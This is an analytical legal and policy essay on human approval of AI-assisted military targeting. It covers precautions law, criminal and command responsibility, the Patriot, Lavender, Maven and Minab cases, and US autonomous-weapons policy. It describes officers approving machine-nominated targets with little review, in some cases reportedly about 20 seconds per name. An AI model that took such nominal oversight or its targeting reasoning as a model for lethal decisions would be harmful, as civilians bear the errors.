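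Suppose the test report on the officer's software shows that it often mistakes shared family phones for military ones. If she could have opened a one-page summary from her screen, that fact was available to her. She could not have read 200 pages in four minutes, but she might have read them the month before, much as Duff's driver should have had his car checked before he set out. If the report was too secret for her to see, her commanders could still have read it and warned her. If nobody tested the software on shared phones, the people who fielded it most need to justify that decision. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand.

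No international court appears to have ruled on how much care an AI-assisted attack requires. The closest guidance comes from a committee that advised the ICTY's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. It said that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate. A force might cite this to defend using software that is usually right. Quéguiner adds that investigators must still examine each incident, and that repeated harm must lead the force to change its precautions. Knowing the software's error rate therefore helps a commander's defence if they act on it, but weakens it if they change nothing after repeated errors.

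### Ninety per cent, ten minutes and a second sensor

In a variation of this case, the officer has ten minutes instead of four. The software's confidence score is 90%, and a drone with a good camera is five minutes away and not needed elsewhere.

She needs to know what the 90% measures. If the score is calibrated, nine in ten buildings with that score are command posts. But the figure may instead mean that the software finds 90% of all command posts, which is far less reassuring. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings, 20 of them command posts, and the software also flags 1% of the ordinary ones. It would flag 18 command posts and about 100 ordinary buildings, so a flagged building would have only about a 15% chance of being a command post. The figure may also be a raw score that nobody has checked against what the buildings turned out to be.

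Even a calibrated score is accurate only on average across the cases in the test. It may be too high for a district where cousins share phones, and it does not account for forged intercepts unless it was designed to. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* proposes giving commanders a calibrated confidence statement that reflects checks on whether the images and signals are authentic.

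The score also covers only part of what she has to decide. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides target verification into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. In the officer's case, someone must decide whether a command post is a military objective, whether this house has the features of a command post, and whether the house on her screen is the right house today. The 90% probably concerns the features. It does not show whether the phone traffic is a week old or how many children live next door.

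She should then send the drone. The American manual lists fresh visual identification as a feasible precaution, along with checking the reliability of the supporting information, consulting the list of sites that forces must not strike, and reviewing earlier approvals when circumstances change. Here the flight takes five minutes and the drone isn't needed elsewhere. If she skips it, she has not done everything feasible, whether the score is 90% or 97%. The answer could change if the drone were protecting a patrol under fire.

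The result of the flight can matter a lot. Suppose the score is calibrated and the camera would pick up signs of military use, such as guards or couriers, at 80% of real command posts and 10% of ordinary houses. Out of 1,000 nominations like hers, 900 are command posts and 100 are ordinary houses.

| What the drone shows | Command posts | Ordinary houses | Chance that the house is a command post |
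|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of military use | 720 | 10 | about 99% |
| No such signs | 180 | 90 | about 67% |

If the drone finds nothing, there is still a one-in-three chance that the building is somebody's home. That is doubt in any ordinary sense, and on Quéguiner's reading the officer must get more information before she attacks. The calculation assumes that the drone's errors are independent of the software's. A second phone intercept would add much less, because if a cousin were using the commander's phone, both intercepts would be misleading.

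If the drone finds guards, she still has to consider proportionality. She should ask who else is inside, whether the walls of the neighbouring house would survive the blast, and whether a smaller bomb or a strike at another hour would work instead. If children come out into the yard while the aircraft is on its way, she must reassess the attack and stop it if the expected harm has become excessive.

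If the drone arrives late and the ten minutes run out, she has to know why there was a limit. If the aircraft was short of fuel, it can come back. If an enemy attack was about to begin and someone in the house was directing it, she may have done everything feasible. The law then leaves her to decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough, and no treaty sets a percentage.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, published a harder case in 2026. An Australian commander receives a target nomination from an ally's system at 2.47 in the morning. The system gives it a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has ninety seconds to decide. The article says that no published Australian doctrine settles how the rules apply to such a recommendation. Its suggested script has the legal officer ask, among other things, whether the target is lawful on evidence held independently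 of the AI, and what he would ask with ten more seconds. Often there will be no independent evidence, and the article reminds readers that they can say no. American doctrine has a similar gap. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision approved in April 2026 calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them.

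### When carelessness becomes a war crime

An officer who fails to use an available drone to check the target breaks the law of war, but that alone does not make her a war criminal. The crime of attacking civilians requires a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about which states of mind are enough.

The Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The judges in *Galić* held that this includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence. Their judgment also requires the prosecution to show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, although "should have been aware" normally describes negligence. The tribunal's summary gives only "was aware", so the two texts do not settle whether an attacker who should have known the victims were civilians, but did not, commits the crime.

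The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), is narrower. It criminalizes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and its general rule requires that a person mean to cause a consequence or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have generally taken this to exclude recklessness. For a disproportionate attack, the prosecution must show that the accused knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

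In 2021 the legal scholar Marta Bo examined what this means for autonomous weapons. Someone who deploys one seldom wants to hit civilians but may accept a risk of it. Whether anyone can be convicted therefore depends largely on whether the definition of the crime includes accepting such a risk. The same is true of an officer who approves targets nominated by software.

Supporters of including recklessness can cite the Protocol and *Galić*. They can also point out that careless trust in a machine will rarely involve a wish to kill civilians, so a crime limited to intent would not cover most cases of it. Opponents reply that judges should not stretch the words of a criminal statute. They also fear that commanders, who accept some risk to civilians in almost every lawful attack, would hesitate while their own soldiers died. But recklessness covers only unjustified risks, and an officer who has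 used every feasible check has a good defense.

Suppose the officer knew that one nomination in ten was wrong, left the drone idle because she wanted her break, and killed the family. Under *Galić* a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless. At the ICC she would probably be acquitted, because she believed with 90% confidence that the house was a command post.

The general who approves 300 such nominations is a harder case, because he can expect about 30 wrong houses and therefore knows that his orders will kill civilians "in the ordinary course of events", though not which ones. His lawyers would answer that he directed every strike at the enemy and that the court must consider each strike separately. That defence would probably succeed at the ICC. *Galić* gives the prosecution slightly more support, because the judges said that indiscriminate attacks may qualify as direct attacks on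 civilians, and that an apparently disproportionate attack may support the inference that civilians were the real target.

An officer's own armed forces can punish lesser faults, such as never looking at the file, with a charge like the one for dereliction of duty in the *John S. McCain* case, but then the institution that set her time limit also decides whether to punish her.

### What her superiors must do

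Command responsibility covers subordinates' crimes that a commander knew or should have known about. Miller writes that the commander is liable for failing to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent, report and punish them. The Rome Statute sets a less demanding standard for civilian superiors. According to the Case Matrix Network's outline of the proof needed, they are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them. A defence minister who never asked about wrong strikes is therefore less likely to be liable than a colonel who did the same.

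Command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate. If the officer was only negligent, she committed no war crime, and the colonel had none to prevent. The "should have known" standard then does not apply to the colonel, even though it seems to fit a commander who left the software's test report unread. The software cannot count as the subordinate instead, because it cannot commit a crime.

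If there has been a crime, the colonel's liability depends on what he did about it. The leading case concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The ICC convicted him in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is to control troops in another country from a distance. A commander may choose the measure that least disrupts his operations, as long as he can reasonably expect it to work.

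The colonel therefore need not withdraw the software after the first reckless approval if a compulsory drone flight would probably prevent another. A reminder to "exercise caution" would not be enough if his officers still had only four minutes per house. The majority's approach protects commanders from judges who imagine better options afterwards, but critics fear it also rewards commanders who stay far away and do little.

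### Is the existing law enough?

Miller, a lawyer in the US Army, thinks command responsibility can serve as the model for controlling autonomous weapons. Commanders would have to understand what a weapon can and cannot do and explain this to their forces, limit at least where and for how long it operates, and be able to investigate when it does something unexpected. He argues that the duties to train and investigate preserve accountability even when nobody foresaw what the weapon would do. For example, once a commander learns from an investigation into an attack on the wrong house that people share phones, he can no longer claim that he could not have known.

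Several arguments support this view. The duty to do "everything feasible" already covers any tool an army may acquire, including those not yet invented. A new treaty that required, say, two minutes of review for each target might make two minutes all that anyone had to do. And if armies do not obey the present rules or investigate their own strikes, they might not obey new rules either.

The researcher Khyati Singh argues in *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that present law leaves an accountability void, because it puts the whole burden on a person who may approve attacks in name only. She proposes that this person must be able to explain why the system chose the target and what the system cannot distinguish, must have realistic time for a legal assessment, and must be free in practice to refuse. A competent lawyer could derive most of these requirements from Article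 57, so her proposals mainly show how little the existing duties specify.

Existing law requires enough care, but its consequences for people who fail to take that care are much weaker. An officer who carelessly trusts the software has broken her duty to verify, but her carelessness is not a crime at the International Criminal Court. Because she has committed no crime, her colonel is not liable there for failing to prevent one.

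State responsibility partly fills this gap, because it does not require proof of anyone's criminal intent. A state answers for what its armed forces do, and the Protocol requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. According to Quéguiner, the state is responsible for a negligent act but not for a mistake made despite all feasible precautions. The officer's state therefore owes compensation for the family's deaths if she left the drone idle, but not if she checked everything and the enemy had cleverly faked a command post. Getting the state to pay is difficult, because the relatives will seldom have a court to go to and their own government may not press the claim.

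In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could commit serious violations of the law of war without any person acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be liable for the resulting harm. A tort is a civil wrong, for which the wrongdoer pays compensation without being convicted of a crime. If her approach were applied to the officer's software, the relatives would not have to prove what was in the officer's mind. Compensation would come from the government, which chose the software, set the pace and could afford another drone.

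A rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. States would also have to agree to a tribunal or claims commission that could make them pay, and those that use the most AI have the least reason to agree. The scheme would leave out some harm unless it also covered lawful mistakes, which armies would resist paying for. Even if it did cover them, a government could settle quickly and keep its files closed, so the relatives would be paid without learning why the software selected that house.

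## What have human approvers done in AI-assisted targeting so far?

Armed forces rarely publish how long an officer looked at a target before approving it, or what information the officer looked at. Outsiders rely on a few official reviews, anonymous accounts that soldiers and officials give to journalists, and government denials. They have even less information about some weapons, such as Ukraine's Saker Scout drone. Human Rights Watch lists it among autonomous weapons that use AI, but there is little firm public evidence of what an operator approves before such a drone homes in on a target. The fullest official account concerns a system older than modern AI.

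### The Patriot shoot-downs

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing its two crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot (FlightGlobal, 2004). Patriot's software had misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews operating Patriot were supposed to notice such errors, as people who review AI output are now.

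The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, when crews have almost no time to think. But in 30 days of fighting, Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

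Real targets were so rare that even a tiny error rate mattered, as with the few command posts in a city of 10,000 buildings. American batteries wrongly attacked two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only 11 targets in the whole campaign, so 18% of their engagements destroyed a friendly aircraft.

Even an operator who doubted the label on his screen might have struggled to check it. The equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars, and the board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

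The Army Research Laboratory investigated the crews' part at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who was worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation". In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports his team's finding that tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified objects, but the crews' training did not account for this. Crews practised routines instead of judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. An Army inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

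The Patriot crews were close to being nominal approvers because they lacked the information and skill to correct the machine. Hawley warns against blaming them too much, since they did what the Army had taught them. He traces the failure to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The board likewise recommended giving operators more control, and the U.S. Army reported changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. These reviewers looked past the person at the controls, which Elish says the public often fails to do after an accident.

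### Lavender and the Gospel

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israel's army used software to propose targets much faster than its analysts could. A system called the Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that the enemy may be using. It recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on.

The army has acknowledged using the Gospel. In a November 2023 statement on its website, it said the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Like a low refusal rate, a complete match could mean that the machine was accurate or that the analysts were copying it.

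The second system, Lavender, rates people, and almost everything known about its use comes from unnamed sources. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They told him that Lavender rated how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly checked several hundred of the names by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

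One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The reported check would have caught very few of Lavender's errors, because it could expose one only if the person was a woman. According to the officers, the people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most of these would have been men, so a reviewer could have done the check correctly every time and still approved them. More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to check something other than the person's sex.

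The army rejected this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that it was a list of people whom soldiers were free to attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

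Part of this dispute is about words, since a database can include a score that software has calculated. The disagreement about what analysts did matters more. Both sides could be telling the truth, because an army can have a rule that its officers ignore under pressure. The officers may also have had a motive to exaggerate the machine's role, since that would make them look less responsible for the deaths. But six people gave broadly consistent accounts, and some of what they said reflected badly on themselves, as when one described having "zero added value as a human".

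The army could do a lot to settle the question with its records, if they show how long analysts spent on each name and which files they opened. Human Rights Watch has since examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports the claim that the lists contained errors but does not confirm the 20-second figure. No independent investigator appears to have published an audit of the reviews or a count of the strikes that began with a name from Lavender.

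If the officers' account is accurate, they were nominal approvers by almost any test. They had no time, they did not look at independent evidence, and their superiors had already decided that the list was good enough. The superiors knew about the 10%, so they were in the same position as the general who approves 300 nominations.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States' main system is Maven, made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan and coordinate operations, including choosing targets. According to Human Rights Watch, American forces reportedly used Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons during the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The government has said publicly that it used AI to find potential targets and speed up decisions.

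*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports what anonymous officials told Bloomberg about where people came into this process. A proposed target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, image specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and finally the crew who launch the weapon. Maven now sits between the original intelligence and the later stages of review. Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes.

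People still had to approve each strike, but the process that produced strikes for their approval was much faster. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long each review took, because many people were working at once and had started before the war. Nobody has publicly reported how long a lawyer or commander typically spent on a target, so there is no figure comparable to Lavender's 20 seconds.

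### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had once had a compound that included the school's land.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school in Minab, and as late as July President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. But the evidence that U.S. forces carried it out is strong. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported within days that American military investigators thought U.S. forces were responsible. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts later identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk,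 a missile Iran does not possess.

The number of deaths is less certain, because the main counts come from Iranian officials. Early on, Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media put the total at 168. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports that the Minab prosecutor later counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Bloomberg's figures are more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Human Rights Watch matched some of the names on lists of victims with names on body bags and caskets. The American government has not confirmed any figure, and in March Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who doubted the Iranian numbers.

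Old data is the best supported of the possible causes. American officials have said that outdated intelligence was a problem, and anyone can check part of this against commercial satellite images. The images suggest that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when the site went into Maven.

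The evidence about AI is weaker and comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They said that some staff relied too much on Maven because they expected it to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence. They did not claim that it invented the target or misread an image. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The officials and Palantir could both be right, and if the staff thought the software was checking the data while the company thought the government was, nobody was checking it. Palantir has since added a function that looks for such faults and has already found some, according to a person familiar with the work.

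The wrong label would have been in the database even without Maven. A slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph, but nobody can be sure they would have. The hurry also came partly from a human decision to order an overwhelming first day of strikes.

Human checks had also weakened. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site. A review would have included mapping the civilians nearby, but it is unclear whether it would have exposed the error.

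In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission judged the strike more harshly, finding reasonable grounds to call it a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission's account of the intelligence differs from Bloomberg's. It says the Americans relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. The mission held that this went beyond negligence, because the United States struck while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

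That finding is hard to apply to any one person if Bloomberg's sources are right. Staff who expected Maven to flag old data may not have been aware of the risk at all, and their trust in the machine would then help them against a charge of recklessness. The analyst who had noticed the changes knew more, but there is no sign that this knowledge reached the people who approved the target. The mission did not face this problem because it was assessing a state's conduct, and its standard of "reasonable grounds" is much lower than a criminal court would require. Its findings are not binding. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected them, and that the State Department accused the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of bias against America and Jews.

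The people who approved the strike resembled nominal approvers in some ways. They had little time and a false label, and they may have been wrong about what the software did. But ordinary satellite pictures could have corrected them, which makes at least some of them more like the detective who never phoned the employer. It would help to know whether anybody in the chain opened a recent image of the site, and whether a lawyer or commander could have removed the site from the list without strong resistance.

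The Pentagon's report may contain the answers. A general from outside Central Command has led the investigation since March, and investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, sources said Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not appear to have come out by early December.

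A bill in the House of Representatives would make the Pentagon give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days would not have begun even if the bill passed.

### Who has been punished?

There is no well-known case of a court convicting someone, or an army announcing that it had disciplined someone, for approving a target that an AI system had proposed. This is weak evidence that nobody has faced consequences, because armies often keep discipline private. The Defense Science Board's public summary of the Patriot shoot-downs recommended no action against individuals. The Army expressed regret and condolences for the three deaths. The Minab families have little prospect of compensation from the United States unless it accepts responsibility.

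Militaries' responses to mistaken strikes with no known AI involvement give some idea of what to expect. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members and made small payments to victims' families, but charged nobody with a crime. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers from the aid organisation World Central Kitchen, and within days the army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders.

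Light punishment therefore predates AI targeting, but AI could make any punishment rarer. In Kunduz and in the World Central Kitchen case, the armies said their people had broken the rules, which gave them grounds for discipline. The Patriot crews had mostly followed their training. An officer who approved a name from Lavender in 20 seconds may have been doing what her superiors allowed. If an army makes quick approval its normal procedure, it can hardly discipline people for following it, and any case would have to be against those who set the procedure.

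After Kabul, the Pentagon changed its procedures instead of punishing anyone, and built up the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut. The teams' reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so skipping the reviews at Minab did not in itself break a rule.

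## What level of human control over weapons have states accepted?

States broadly accept that people must remain responsible for what weapons do, but not that a person must approve each attack, and no treaty requires such approval. Most of the argument has been over two phrases. The United States wants weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", while many other states and campaigners demand "meaningful human control".

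### Two formulas

The American phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on where a weapon operates. For example, a system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into) over a crowded city, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

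A commander can exercise judgment before she launches a weapon, even if she can't stop it afterwards. "Control" suggests that somebody can still affect the result, but some versions of meaningful human control don't require this. For example, a commander could meet all of Horowitz and Scharre's conditions before launch. Just Security finds the two phrases equally ambiguous.

The main difference between requiring appropriate human judgment and requiring meaningful human control is that meaningful control sets a minimum. An army that needs fifteen approvals an hour can argue that four minutes of an officer's judgment on each is appropriate to the mission. Under a requirement of meaningful control, the army's need for speed would not matter if four minutes left her unable to understand what she was approving. This is why supporters of meaningful control want a minimum and the United States resists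 one.

At the Geneva talks in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute, the delegation argues that the law of war already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that commanders, operators and the people who approve a weapon are already accountable. It also argues that a fixed standard would handicap armies against enemies who ignore it.

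The argument from existing law is the strongest, but that law does not settle how much a machine may do to prepare a human's judgment. The argument about enemies would also count against most of the law of war, which armies follow even when their opponents don't. It is more convincing for defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person could be fatal, but a treaty could make an exception for such defences. The Lieber Institute's article is fairly sympathetic to the American position, yet it warns that human judgment can become nominal when software produces thousands of targets, as it reportedly did in Gaza. It suggests adding minimum review procedures and stricter control of the riskiest functions, which would bring the American formula much closer to its rival.

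### Dignity and accuracy

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if they never hit the wrong target. They think taking a life is so serious that a person should have to recognise it as a life and decide to end it, which a machine that matches a body to a profile cannot do. Sparrow's complaint about treating people like vermin is similar, although his concern was whether anyone could be held responsible. NDTV reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called such weapons "morally repugnant".

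One objection to the argument from dignity is that soldiers have long killed people they never saw, with artillery and bombs. But a gunner does at least decide that there are people at a certain place whom she should attack. The argument also counts against much human approval of targets, because an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man has hardly considered his life. It gives no reason to object to a weapon that attacks only missiles or empty vehicles.

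The best argument for autonomous weapons is that they may kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. They do not shoot out of fear, anger or exhaustion, and an unmanned vehicle can wait for a clearer view when waiting would be too dangerous for a soldier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) claims that AI can make operations more precise and so minimise harm to civilians. If that is right, insisting on a slower and less accurate person would lead to more deaths, and the dignity of those civilians matters too.

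Whether it is right depends on the machine and the battlefield, and armies have published little that would let anyone compare the two. Targeting experts quoted by NDTV hope software could check proposed targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might have saved the school in Minab. This supports giving reviewers better software, but it doesn't show that armies could do without reviewers.

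Greater accuracy can also lead to more deaths if it makes attacks easier. Suppose AI cuts the share of strikes that wrongly hit civilians from 4% to 2%, but lets an army attack 300 targets in the time it once needed for 100. The number of wrongful strikes rises from four to six. The army might answer that the war will end sooner. That could be true, but the army would need evidence that faster attacks shorten the war, as well as evidence that the weapon is accurate.

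### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 sets out how the Pentagon may approve autonomous weapons, but it contains no general rule that a human must be in the loop. When the Pentagon revised it in 2023, Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). American officials sometimes describe the directive as requiring a human in the loop, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who did so.

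The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) puts most of its demands on designers and senior officials. They must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays and switch its functions on and off. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before forces receive it.

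Some weapons are exempt from this senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks by firing at objects such as incoming rockets.

Just Security gives an example in which it is unclear whether a weapon belongs in this last category. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected. If they are not, the drones are choosing the targets, and the weapon should have gone through the senior review.

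Whether a person decides on an attack may also depend on how forces choose to use a weapon, rather than on what it can do. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. Removing that step could be much quicker than building a new drone. Under the directive, senior officials must approve an existing weapon that is modified to act autonomously, so the safeguard depends on them. There have been no reports that American forces have authorised an offensive weapon without a human in the loop, though the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out.

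In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that anticipates a smaller human role. The Pentagon has not published the doctrine, but Bloomberg has seen it. NDTV reports that it describes current practice as human in the loop and envisions a move to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages come from a chapter about the future, so they are a forecast and not permission to use such weapons. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but did not explain which decisions are critical.

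On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The new version had not come out by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays the Washington Post. There has been no public sign of it since, so for now outsiders can hold the Pentagon only to the 2023 text.

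The memorandum gives some idea of what the new directive may contain. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and to operate within the law. But the White House defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a human on the loop can do. The section on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but does not mention foreign civilians whom an AI-assisted strike might kill.

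Congress may write its own rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill for 2027 that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain some of what it means. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what the Pentagon would have to provide:

- supervision by human operators, with the information they need to monitor the system;
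- ways to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- testing against realistic opponents, and a senior review like the one in the directive;
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The bill would also ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It deals with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might cover targeting software that the directive leaves out. The record of near misses could be especially useful, since a commander who can look up earlier errors has less excuse for repeating them. But the bill also urges the Pentagon to make full use of these technologies, and the office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

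The House committee's version would also require the Pentagon to update its directive but would leave more of the detail to it, the Arms Control Association reports. Congress had not settled the final bill in early October, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so the list is still only a proposal.

### May a supplier set the limits?

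In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over who may decide how the military uses a commercial model. Anthropic, which supplied Claude for classified work, wanted contractual limits on using it for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed "any lawful use" of the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. A manufacturer may know better than its customer where its product fails, and firms in other industries often refuse to approve uses they consider unsafe. Restricting the technology to lawful uses is also a weak limit, because no American statute generally requires a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

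The Pentagon can answer that decisions about war belong to elected leaders and the commanders under them. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a firm that could veto one use of force might veto another for political or commercial reasons. Commanders also need to know that a tool will keep working during an operation. The official quoted by NOTUS said responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command".

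NSPM-11 has made the Pentagon's side of this argument presidential policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this requirement as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though the memorandum does not order any company to sell.

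The government has a much stronger case against a supplier that can switch off software during a war than against one that states its limits before the contract is signed, because a buyer who knows the limits can go elsewhere. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI that refers to existing policy requirements for human control. How much protection this provides depends on whether the agreement allows those policies to change.

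A supplier's warning can matter even if the military rejects it, because in Sparrow's view it passes the risk to whoever deploys the weapon. If a company tells the Pentagon that its model is too unreliable to make final decisions, and commanders let the model make them anyway, those commanders will struggle to claim later that nobody could have known it was unreliable.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

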